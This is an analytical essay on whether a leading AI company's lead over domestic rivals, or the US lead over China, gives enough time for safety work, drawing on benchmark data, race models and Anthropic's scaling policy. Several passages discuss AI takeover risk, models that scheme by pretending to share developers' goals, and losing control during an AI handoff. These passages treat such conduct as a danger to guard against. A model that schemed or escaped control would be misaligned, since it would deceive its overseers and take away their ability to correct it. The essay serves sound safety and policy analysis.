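# Company Lead and National Lead: Which Margin Gives Time for AI Safety

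## The two leads, their size and the time they could buy

A few companies, called frontier developers, build AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta; in China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (which also trades as Z.ai). They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and their governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. Many people who run or study these companies think that models somewhat more capable than today's could be dangerous, because such a model might help someone attack computer systems or build a weapon, or might act against its developers' intentions and escape their control. Developers need time to test a model for these dangers, train it to behave as they intend (alignment) and protect it from theft. A developer with rivals close behind has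 reason to fear that they will overtake it if it takes that time.

How much time the leading company can spend on safety depends on how far ahead it is of its rivals at home and abroad. The **company lead** is the time its nearest domestic rival would need to reach its present capability. The **national lead** is the time the best developer in China would need to reach the best American developer's present capability. Both leads are lengths of time, though newspapers often report the gap between the two countries as a percentage of a test score.

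**Safety time** is delay in capability progress that developers use to test, align and secure models before they build more capable ones. A lead can provide safety time but does not guarantee it. If a data centre opens late and delays a company's next model by two months, those months are safety time only if somebody uses them for safety work.

### When to spend a lead

A lead allows only one slowdown, because the rival catches up during it. So a company that wants to use its lead for safety has to choose when to slow down, and the usual advice is to wait until it is just short of the capability level it considers dangerous.

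An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the leading company is twelve months of full-speed work away from a dangerous model, and its only rival is three months behind and never changes speed. If the leader pauses now for three months, both companies reach the dangerous level in month fifteen. If the leader instead works at full speed for twelve months and stops just short of that level, it can still wait three months before the rival gets there. The first dangerous model arrives on the same date either way, but the late pause lets the leader's researchers study that model's immediate predecessor instead of a system a year short of it. The predecessor is far more likely to show the same faults as the dangerous model. It can also do much more of the safety research itself, so researchers get more done in each month of delay.

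The case for waiting has two weaknesses. Nobody can reliably tell where the dangerous level lies, so a company that plans to stop just short of it may overshoot it. The example also assumes that the three-month lead will still exist in month twelve, but the record of the last three years suggests that first place is not stable at all.

### From AI races to a ladder of plans

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how competition can reduce caution in AI development. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The first to finish wins, unless its own carelessness causes a disaster. A team that is far ahead can take precautions and still win, while evenly matched teams cut them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were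 surprised to find that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

A careful team with a comfortable lead might therefore be good to have, but people worried about AI have always disagreed about this. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* listed "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of helpful intervention, but called the idea highly controversial because many of its intended readers assumed that such projects do more harm than good. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to hold a healthy lead over China, eventually through a single government project, partly because that lead would leave a margin for getting safety right at the critical stage, whereas a neck-and-neck race would leave none.

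These writers treated a margin as something one has or lacks, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much time it would provide. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he sorted possible futures by how much political will exists to deal with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and gave a length of time for each level of will.

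| Plan | Who supplies the time | How much | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI capability grows slowly and under control |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company, out of its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
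| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little backing | Almost none | Spend a little compute on reducing risk, get what research they can out of the models, prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Nobody | None | Try to build political will |

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. In a handoff, people pass the work, including keeping later AI systems safe, to AI systems they have decided to trust. Plans C and D both aim for a handoff because neither leaves enough time for people to solve the safety problem themselves.

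Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These figures are judgements that nobody can check against a record. The order of the plans is more robust, and so is the size of the steps between them. The time available falls from ten years to a few months, a factor of more than ten, and most of that loss comes between Plan A and Plan B, in which the US government acts without an international agreement. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies decide what happens.

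The later *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* widens Plan C's range to a lead of 1 to 12 months. It makes explicit that either a trailing American company or a foreign one can end the leader's pause, a point the 2025 ladder left in the background. The roadmap also applies Plan C to a case that resembles Plan B, in which the US government is worried enough to regulate AI companies as hard as it can without losing to China, but is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects. The time available is then the national lead. The roadmap assumes that the people in charge lean towards pressing on and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning. It acknowledges that a plan with so little time and so little will behind it does not ensure a high degree of safety.

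(The name Plan A has since acquired a second use. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its own Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list and a positive vision. It is a separate document from the top rung of Greenblatt's ladder.)

Plan B depends on a national lead and Plan C on a company lead, so the current length of each lead matters a lot.

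### The company lead

Most estimates rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score per model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median stay was about seven weeks. The longest of these stays, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

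The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times", which is easy to misread because Epoch AI counted changes in the leading model, even when both models came from the same company. GPT-5's 61 days at the top ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days without a break, which Epoch AI counted as two shorter leads.

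Tenure can also overstate how much time a company has to pause. It measures the wait from one record to the next, and the lead shrinks during that wait. If a rival overtakes the leader seven weeks after a release, a leader that decided to pause about halfway through had only three or four weeks left. The count treats any higher score as a new record, however small the difference. Epoch AI says that several tenures would lengthen moderately if only statistically significant changes counted.

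A better estimate of the gap is the time it took a different company to match each new high score. The figures below, calculated from Epoch AI's table of scores, makers and release dates, show the number of days from each record-setting release to the first model by another American company that came within one index point. Epoch AI treats scores within that margin as equal when it compares countries.

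| High mark | Score | Released | First match by another US company | Score | Released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | Aug 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 | Nov 18, 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 | Nov 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 153.8 | Dec 11, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7 | Dec 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 155.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 56 |
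| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9 | Mar 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 158.3 | May 28, 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.3 | Apr 23, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 161.0 | June 9, 2026 | 47 |

The company lead on release day ranged from about three weeks to about fifteen, with a middle value of eight weeks. At least once there was no lead. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and their scores differ by 0.3 points.

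The company lead can also be estimated from the difference in scores. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month, up from about 8 points a year before then. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI's best model was 3 points ahead of Anthropic's, a lead of a little under two and a half months. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the difference was 0.3 points, or about a week. Both estimates have wide margins of error. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161 on the index, with a confidence interval from 158 to 170, and the interval for Claude Fable 5 is almost the same, so nobody can say with confidence which model was better.

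On these figures, the leading American company sometimes has a two-month lead, the lower end of Plan C, but often does not, and its lead has not come near nine months since GPT-4. The leader also keeps changing. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), which looked at revenue and reputation as well as test scores, put OpenAI in front through the autumn of 2025, then Google, then Anthropic by the spring, with OpenAI narrowing the gap again in late April. A safety-minded company that hopes to use its lead at the right moment therefore cannot be sure a year ahead that it will be in front then.

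### The national lead

The US lead over China is longer than the company lead, and people have measured it more often. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen.

For each day, the researchers take the highest score any Chinese model had reached and find the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, counting differences under one point as ties. The gap is the time between the two dates. It reached fourteen months in May 2024 because Chinese models took until then to surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The researchers left out the first model from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

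In the index's mid-2026 scores, the best Chinese model is Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on May 19, 2026, with 153.2. American models had been at that level until December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. By the same rule, the gap was a little over five months at Qwen3.7-Max's release and about six by mid-June, somewhat less than the long-run average.

The US government has its own estimate. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To merge them it borrowed a technique from school testing called item response theory. Each model has a hidden ability θ and each question a hidden difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers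 correctly is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities to the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and then asked which earlier American model had the same ability. The answer was GPT-5, about eight months old at the time. On CAISI's scale every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task were about twelve times better.

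DeepSeek's own published results showed a smaller gap, with V4 Pro about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The six-month difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests. On well-known public exams, V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5, scoring 90 percent against 96 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 96 against 99 on a mathematics contest. On a software task that CAISI built and never published, V4 Pro got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. On a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are also kept private, the scores were 46 and 79. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, which answers the suspicion that it picked the ones that made the Chinese model look bad.

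Epoch AI's index, which draws on different tests, gives some independent support for CAISI's reading. It also puts V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, at 149.7 and 150.0. But the national lead depends on China's best developer, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores higher on the same index, at 151.4. Measured against Kimi, the American lead in late April was about five months. The eight-month figure is a sound estimate of how far DeepSeek was behind, but it probably slightly overstates how far China was.

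Most other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, in a study that NDTV reported, found the leading Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That comparison is relevant because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. On the same page, Epoch also gives the gap as 8 index points, which is more than six months at 15 points a year. The estimate can therefore shift by two months depending on whether the lag is measured from dates or converted from scores.

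The index itself also adds uncertainty. Epoch AI refits it whenever new models and benchmarks are added, which changes old scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the edition used for the seven-month average and 146.6 in the mid-2026 edition, a rise equivalent to about a month and a half, though the model had not changed. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. The difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's suggests how large that effect can be.

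**Percentages and months.** Some of the most quoted figures are much more dramatic, but they are percentage gaps in performance, which do not translate into months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' performance shortfall fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Test scores bunch together as models approach full marks, so two models with similar scores can differ widely in ability, as CAISI's science questions and its unpublished software task show for the same pair of models.

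El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg Businessweek analysis, describes a test with the same difficulty. The journalists and the evaluation company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online shop for an imaginary coffee seller. The work cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is good evidence that a Chinese model is the better buy for building a shop. But most of the models got a perfect score for function, so the test cannot show which country's best model is more capable. The article also claims that Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model in July. That claim more seriously challenges the estimates that put the national lead at months, and if it had held up, the lead would have shrunk to weeks.

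Later figures point the other way. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be growing to nine months. It started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and cited tighter rules on renting American chips and new defences against copying. It also cited an Epoch AI report that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, the best American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change in the index's method had lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. The six to seven months is a measurement and agrees with almost all the other evidence, while the nine months is a forecast based on one magazine's reading of events that were only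 weeks old.

A national lead of six to eight months is several times the usual company lead. But even with a compute advantage of about sixteen to one, the US has less time than the one to three years that Greenblatt's Plan B assumes its government will secure.

American officials have drawn opposite lessons from their country's lead over China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", which is an argument against slowing down. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead.

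### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates date a model from its public release, but companies finish models earlier than that. The estimates therefore understate the national lead if American companies wait longer to release than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds two months to the national lead, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from seven months to nine. CAISI also compared only publicly released models, so its eight-month estimate would need a similar addition. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders have few ways to check, because the companies seldom disclose when they finished training.

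The correction to the company lead could go either way, because every American frontier developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's newsletter recounts that partners in a company programme had already been using the model to find and fix bugs ahead of any public release. Judged by public releases, OpenAI was already in front with GPT-5.4 Pro and extended its lead later that month with GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic didn't come within a point of it until June 9, with Claude Fable 5, but may have been level or in front for much of that time. When leads last a few weeks and companies hold models back for months, it is impossible to tell from the public record who is first, and the leading company may not know either.

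A company that would like to use its lead for safety therefore has to guess how many weeks it has, and if it guesses too high, a less careful rival gets to the dangerous level first. The hidden months also do not count as safety time by themselves. ChinaTalk points out that holding back a release does not slow the growth of capability, because one team can train the next model while another tests the finished one.

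## How domestic and foreign rivals together limit a slowdown

A leading company that stops building more capable models stays ahead until a rival catches up. Let d be the company lead (the gap to its nearest domestic rival) and f the national lead (the gap to the best developer in China), both in months.

If the company stops alone, it stays first for d or f months, whichever is shorter. If all the domestic companies stop together, none of them can overtake it, and the country stays first for f months. Stopping together therefore adds f − d months if f is larger than d, and nothing otherwise. The cases below are illustrative, though the first is close to the leads measured in 2026.

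| d (months) | f (months) | Leader stops alone | All domestic companies stop | Gain from joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When f rises from 7 months to 18, a company acting alone gains no time, because its domestic rival still catches up after two months. Export controls that slowed Chinese developers would therefore give American companies more time only if they acted together. When a foreign developer is only one month behind, an agreement among domestic companies adds no time.

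An agreement need not include everybody, because a stop can last as long as the leader's gap to the nearest developer that keeps going. Suppose the leader has domestic rivals two, four and ten months behind it, and a Chinese rival seven months behind. If only the nearest rival joins, the stop can last four months. If the company four months behind also joins, it can last seven. The company ten months behind need not join, because the Chinese developer would catch up first. If the Chinese developer were 18 months behind instead, the stop would end after ten months unless that company joined too. A longer national lead can therefore make a domestic agreement harder to reach, because more companies could catch up before the foreign rival and would have to be included.

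The country risks less from a lone stop than from a joint one. With d = 2 and f = 7, the domestic rival reaches the leader's level after two months and continues, and the Chinese developer reaches it five months later. The national lead falls from seven months to five and stays there, however long the first company waits. A joint stop that runs its full length uses up all seven months. But a lone stop also delays the world's most capable model by only two months, even if the company pauses for a year and has twelve months to work on its own models.

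### Slowing down without stopping

Pacing, which means advancing more slowly than possible without stopping, gives the same total delay as a stop. If all domestic companies work at a fraction v of full speed and the foreign rival keeps going at full speed, the gap closes by 1 − v months every month. The country therefore stays first for

T = f / (1 − v).

With a gap of seven months, the companies can stop for seven months, work at half speed for fourteen, or work at three-quarter speed for twenty-eight. Each option puts them seven months behind their full-speed schedule. For example, they make seven months' progress in fourteen months at half speed.

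The choice between stopping and slowing to half speed still matters for safety work. During a stop, researchers can study one model for the whole seven months. At half speed they have to keep moving on to new models, though outside institutions get twice as much calendar time to prepare. Slowing down also gradually reduces how long companies can stop later. After seven months at half speed, they would have only three and a half months left for a complete stop if they found something alarming.

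*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of a race between two countries. It separates keeping the lead from keeping "catch-up time", the number of months the leader could halt and remain ahead. In the model, a slow leader can stay first indefinitely, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, while its catch-up time shrinks. A government that checked only whether its companies were still ahead would miss this decline.

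### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that rivals keep their speed, that stopping has no further benefit once the leader is overtaken, and that progress is steady. Rivals could instead slow down and give the leader more time, since a follower that learns from the leader's work may slow down when the leader does.

How much being overtaken matters depends on what the new leader can do with its lead. Gan describes a case where two countries agree to pause for 36 months and the follower, six months behind, secretly carries on from the start. The follower passes the paused leader after a year. But once in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead does lasting harm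 only if it can use that lead before the other side recovers, for example to gain a military advantage. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the same doubt about the case for the United States racing. Supporters of a race expect to reach human-level AI a year or two before China, and the essay challenges them to say what they would do before China caught up.

The benefit of a slowdown also depends on how careful the overtaking developer is. A new leader as careful as the old one can begin its own slowdown, but a careless developer may cause a disaster while it is still behind, ending the benefit sooner than calculated.

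### When AI speeds up AI research

Progress would accelerate under recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Gan models the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He takes the period's length at full speed, 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast. By his formula, about 4 percent of the progress happens in the first three months and about half in the last three. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of how fast real companies will move.

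Recursive self-improvement changes how much capability a month represents, but it does not by itself change d or f when they are measured in months. A rival that follows the same path three months behind still needs three months to catch up. Early in this period, the leader's model is slightly better than the rival's, but by the end the leader has finished while the rival is only halfway.

This makes it harder to stop just short of the dangerous level. When half the distance takes three months, a company that stops six weeks too early or too late may be studying a system very unlike the dangerous one, or may already have built the dangerous one.

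The lead in months shrinks if research also speeds up for reasons unrelated to each developer's own models. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity (what that compute can achieve with a given model) doubles only every twelve months because of diminishing returns. A follower with as much compute as the leader reaches each capability level later, when it has more research capacity than the leader had at that level, so it makes the same progress in less time.

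The size of the effect follows from those assumptions. Suppose research capacity grows at a steady rate γ and the follower is where the leader was L months ago. To catch up, it must do as much research as the leader did in those L months. In months of work at today's capacity, that is (1 − e^(−γL))/γ. Over the next T months the follower can do (e^(γT) − 1)/γ. Setting the two equal gives

T = ln(2 − e^(−γL)) / γ.

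If capacity doubles every twelve months, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, the figure Gan reports for a follower with the leader's compute. Followers 2, 7 and 18 months behind catch up in 1.8, 5.0 and 8.6 months, so longer leads shrink by a larger proportion. If compute keeps growing this fast, adding eleven months to a seven-month national lead would therefore provide fewer than four more months in which to stop.

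Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, which makes this an extreme case. Gan's main example is a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that halted. That margin shrinks even while both countries pause, because chips keep accumulating. After both sides had paused for a year, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. A country therefore cannot count on having the same number of months later, even if it keeps the same lead in capability.

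### Will a leader use its margin?

A company with a two-month lead may use none of that time for safety. Formal models of technology races are meant to predict how much caution self-interested competitors will choose.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

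Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a chance of success of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It prefers to hold back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its margin divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. Doubling the margin or halving the enmity would raise its safety to 0.8.

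As in the arithmetic of d and f, only the closest rival limits the leader. But the model gives every team the same enmity, and if enmities differ, the closest rival may not be the one that limits the leader. For example, a domestic rival might be 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign rival 0.35 behind with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival will let the leader win if the leader's safety is no higher than 0.5, but the foreign rival will let it win only if its safety is no higher than 0.35. The foreign rival therefore limits the leader's safety, although it is three and a half times as far behind.

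More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The average distance between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so the leader's margin shrinks as competitors enter. The percentages below are the chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
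| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. Weak teams take the risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The table also shows information increasing the danger, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. This result may depend on their assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) varies how decisive a small lead is. In this model, states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Public information is less risky than private information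 in the model, except when a small lead is highly decisive. So there is no general case for hiding capabilities from rivals.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give another reason for openness. They model two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment and institutions, rises at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the better of the two companies' models is above it. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, pacing can occur but racing cannot. At intermediate levels either can occur, depending on what each company expects of the other.

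Under pacing, a company that is behind always races. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold. The leader's margin still limits how long it can pause alone, as in the arithmetic, but when its rival catches up, the benefit can continue through a joint pause. A joint pause is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a company that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In practice, companies do keep models to themselves for months.

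Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the difference between lone and joint restraint. Three domestic companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe, and each at first devotes half its compute to making models more capable. If one company cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three companies. Gan takes the starting risk of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, so the comparison between lone and joint action is more informative than the risks themselves. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would limit any joint slowdown to f.

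### How a laggard behaves

Counting the months until a rival catches up leaves out what the rival does in the meantime. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a wider gap is safer. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader in capability, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

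*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this view of laggards. People played a simplified AI race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about governments or companies, but the result suggests that being behind can itself make people less careful.

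A few months' lead over a hostile and capable rival is uncomfortably close to the case in which a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Widening the lead could reduce the danger by putting the laggard out of contention, or increase it if the laggard stayed close enough to gamble on catching up. The model cannot be used to predict which would happen with China, because nobody has measured the enmity or the laggard's prospects in the model's terms.

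A very small lead may instead be a reason to negotiate. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the United States and China are, because each faces a serious chance of losing. The paper considers the possibility that AI competition has "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. This could happen if AI started to accelerate economic or military growth. A country well ahead would then gain a lot from extending its lead, while each of two nearly level countries would gain little from its first efforts, because the other could match them.

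This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, in whose model a narrow margin makes teams less cautious, but those teams cannot make agreements with each other. A close rival makes it riskier to slow down alone, but it also makes an agreement more attractive where one is possible. When f is one month, only an agreement that includes the foreign rival can provide much time. Momentum also makes it harder to widen a lead and then use it for safety, because the leader gains the most from continuing to race when its lead is large, which is also when it has the most room to stop.

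### Two races at once

None of these models includes both a race among domestic companies and a race between countries, and possibly no published model does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their two companies might also stand for the United States and China, but the model would then cover only the race between countries. Gan studies the two races in separate papers, and his model of countries treats each one as a single developer, as though its companies were already acting together. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a study of how regulators, developers and users influence one another, recommends modelling competing regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands but does not build such a model.

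Gan tests what happens when a leading country slows its own development while a foreign follower races, and finds that some rules backfire. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the end of the period, when its models are most capable and the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. So even if every domestic company obeys a common rule, the rule's effect depends on when it slows them down as well as by how many months.

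A combined model would also have to include how d and f affect each other. The arithmetic treats them as separate numbers, but American companies that race each other harder may pull further ahead of China or may give Chinese developers more to copy. A short national lead might also make domestic companies more willing to reach an agreement, or make each of them think an agreement is too risky.

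## What a company's lead buys when it slows alone

Without an agreement, a leading company that wants time for safety work has to draw on its own lead, which was usually about eight weeks in the year to June 2026. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap details how a company could use such a lead. It describes Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the company's leaders make major sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, for example by slowing down for several months.

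### Spending the lead

The company in the roadmap first prepares while building more capable models. Once AI has made its research staff about three times as productive, the company also uses its models for safety research, under close supervision. It pauses when a model could run AI development by itself, including safety research, if people could trust it. The company then uses most of its lead to make that model trustworthy, and hands the work over to it.

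During the pause, researchers have to make sure that the model is not scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' goals while working towards others. They also have to get good safety research out of the model. This is hard because much of that research is conceptual, and checking an argument about a future system takes longer than checking whether a program runs.

The company pauses this late so that the model can do most of the safety research itself. A more capable model would add little, because people already need all their time to check what this one produces. A company should pause earlier if it cannot keep its models under control as they become more capable, or if its lead is large enough to pause more than once. It can pause later if it already has a method that reliably prevents scheming in more capable models.

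The pause cannot use up the whole lead, because after the handoff the AI systems still have to train safe successors while less careful rivals catch up. If a company with an eight-week lead reserved two weeks for that training, its researchers would have six weeks to establish that a system able to replace them deserves their trust. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. The roadmap also predicts that real companies will do worse, building past the stopping point without a pause and gradually losing control of the work as people fail to keep up.

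The company can also use its models to get more time from others. The models could develop ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate a danger so clearly that governments act. This may be the best use of a pause for a company whose lead is only a few weeks, since governments could provide years of extra time.

Joshua Clymer's 2025 essay *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives similar advice to an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Magma aggressively builds more capable models until AI substantially speeds up its own research, while its safety staff mostly prepare. Clymer describes three ways for the effort to end: Magma's AI replaces its human researchers and can be trusted to continue, the world agrees on a long pause, or Magma gives up its place at the frontier.

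The roadmap calls that last option "self-immolation". The company stops building more capable models, lets its rivals pass, and puts all its staff and compute into safety. It can then give its methods to whichever company is in front, and its sacrifice shows governments that it takes the danger seriously. But a company that stops alone, for however long, delays the world's most capable model by only about two months. After that, it is studying a model that its rivals have surpassed, so the value of its work depends on whether its methods also work on better models.

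One objection is that the new leader may ignore the methods. The roadmap treats this objection as serious but warns that it is convenient for a company that wants to stay in front. It also says that chief executives would almost certainly refuse to be overtaken.

### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic has made one of its promises to pause depend on its lead. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

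An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains promises that depend on what competitors do. One applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, including AI. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

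Another promise covers the opposite situation, in which every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then at least match those competitors, and delay until it does. Neither promise applies to a close race in which even one competitor is careless. A company is under the most pressure to cut corners in such a race, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay.

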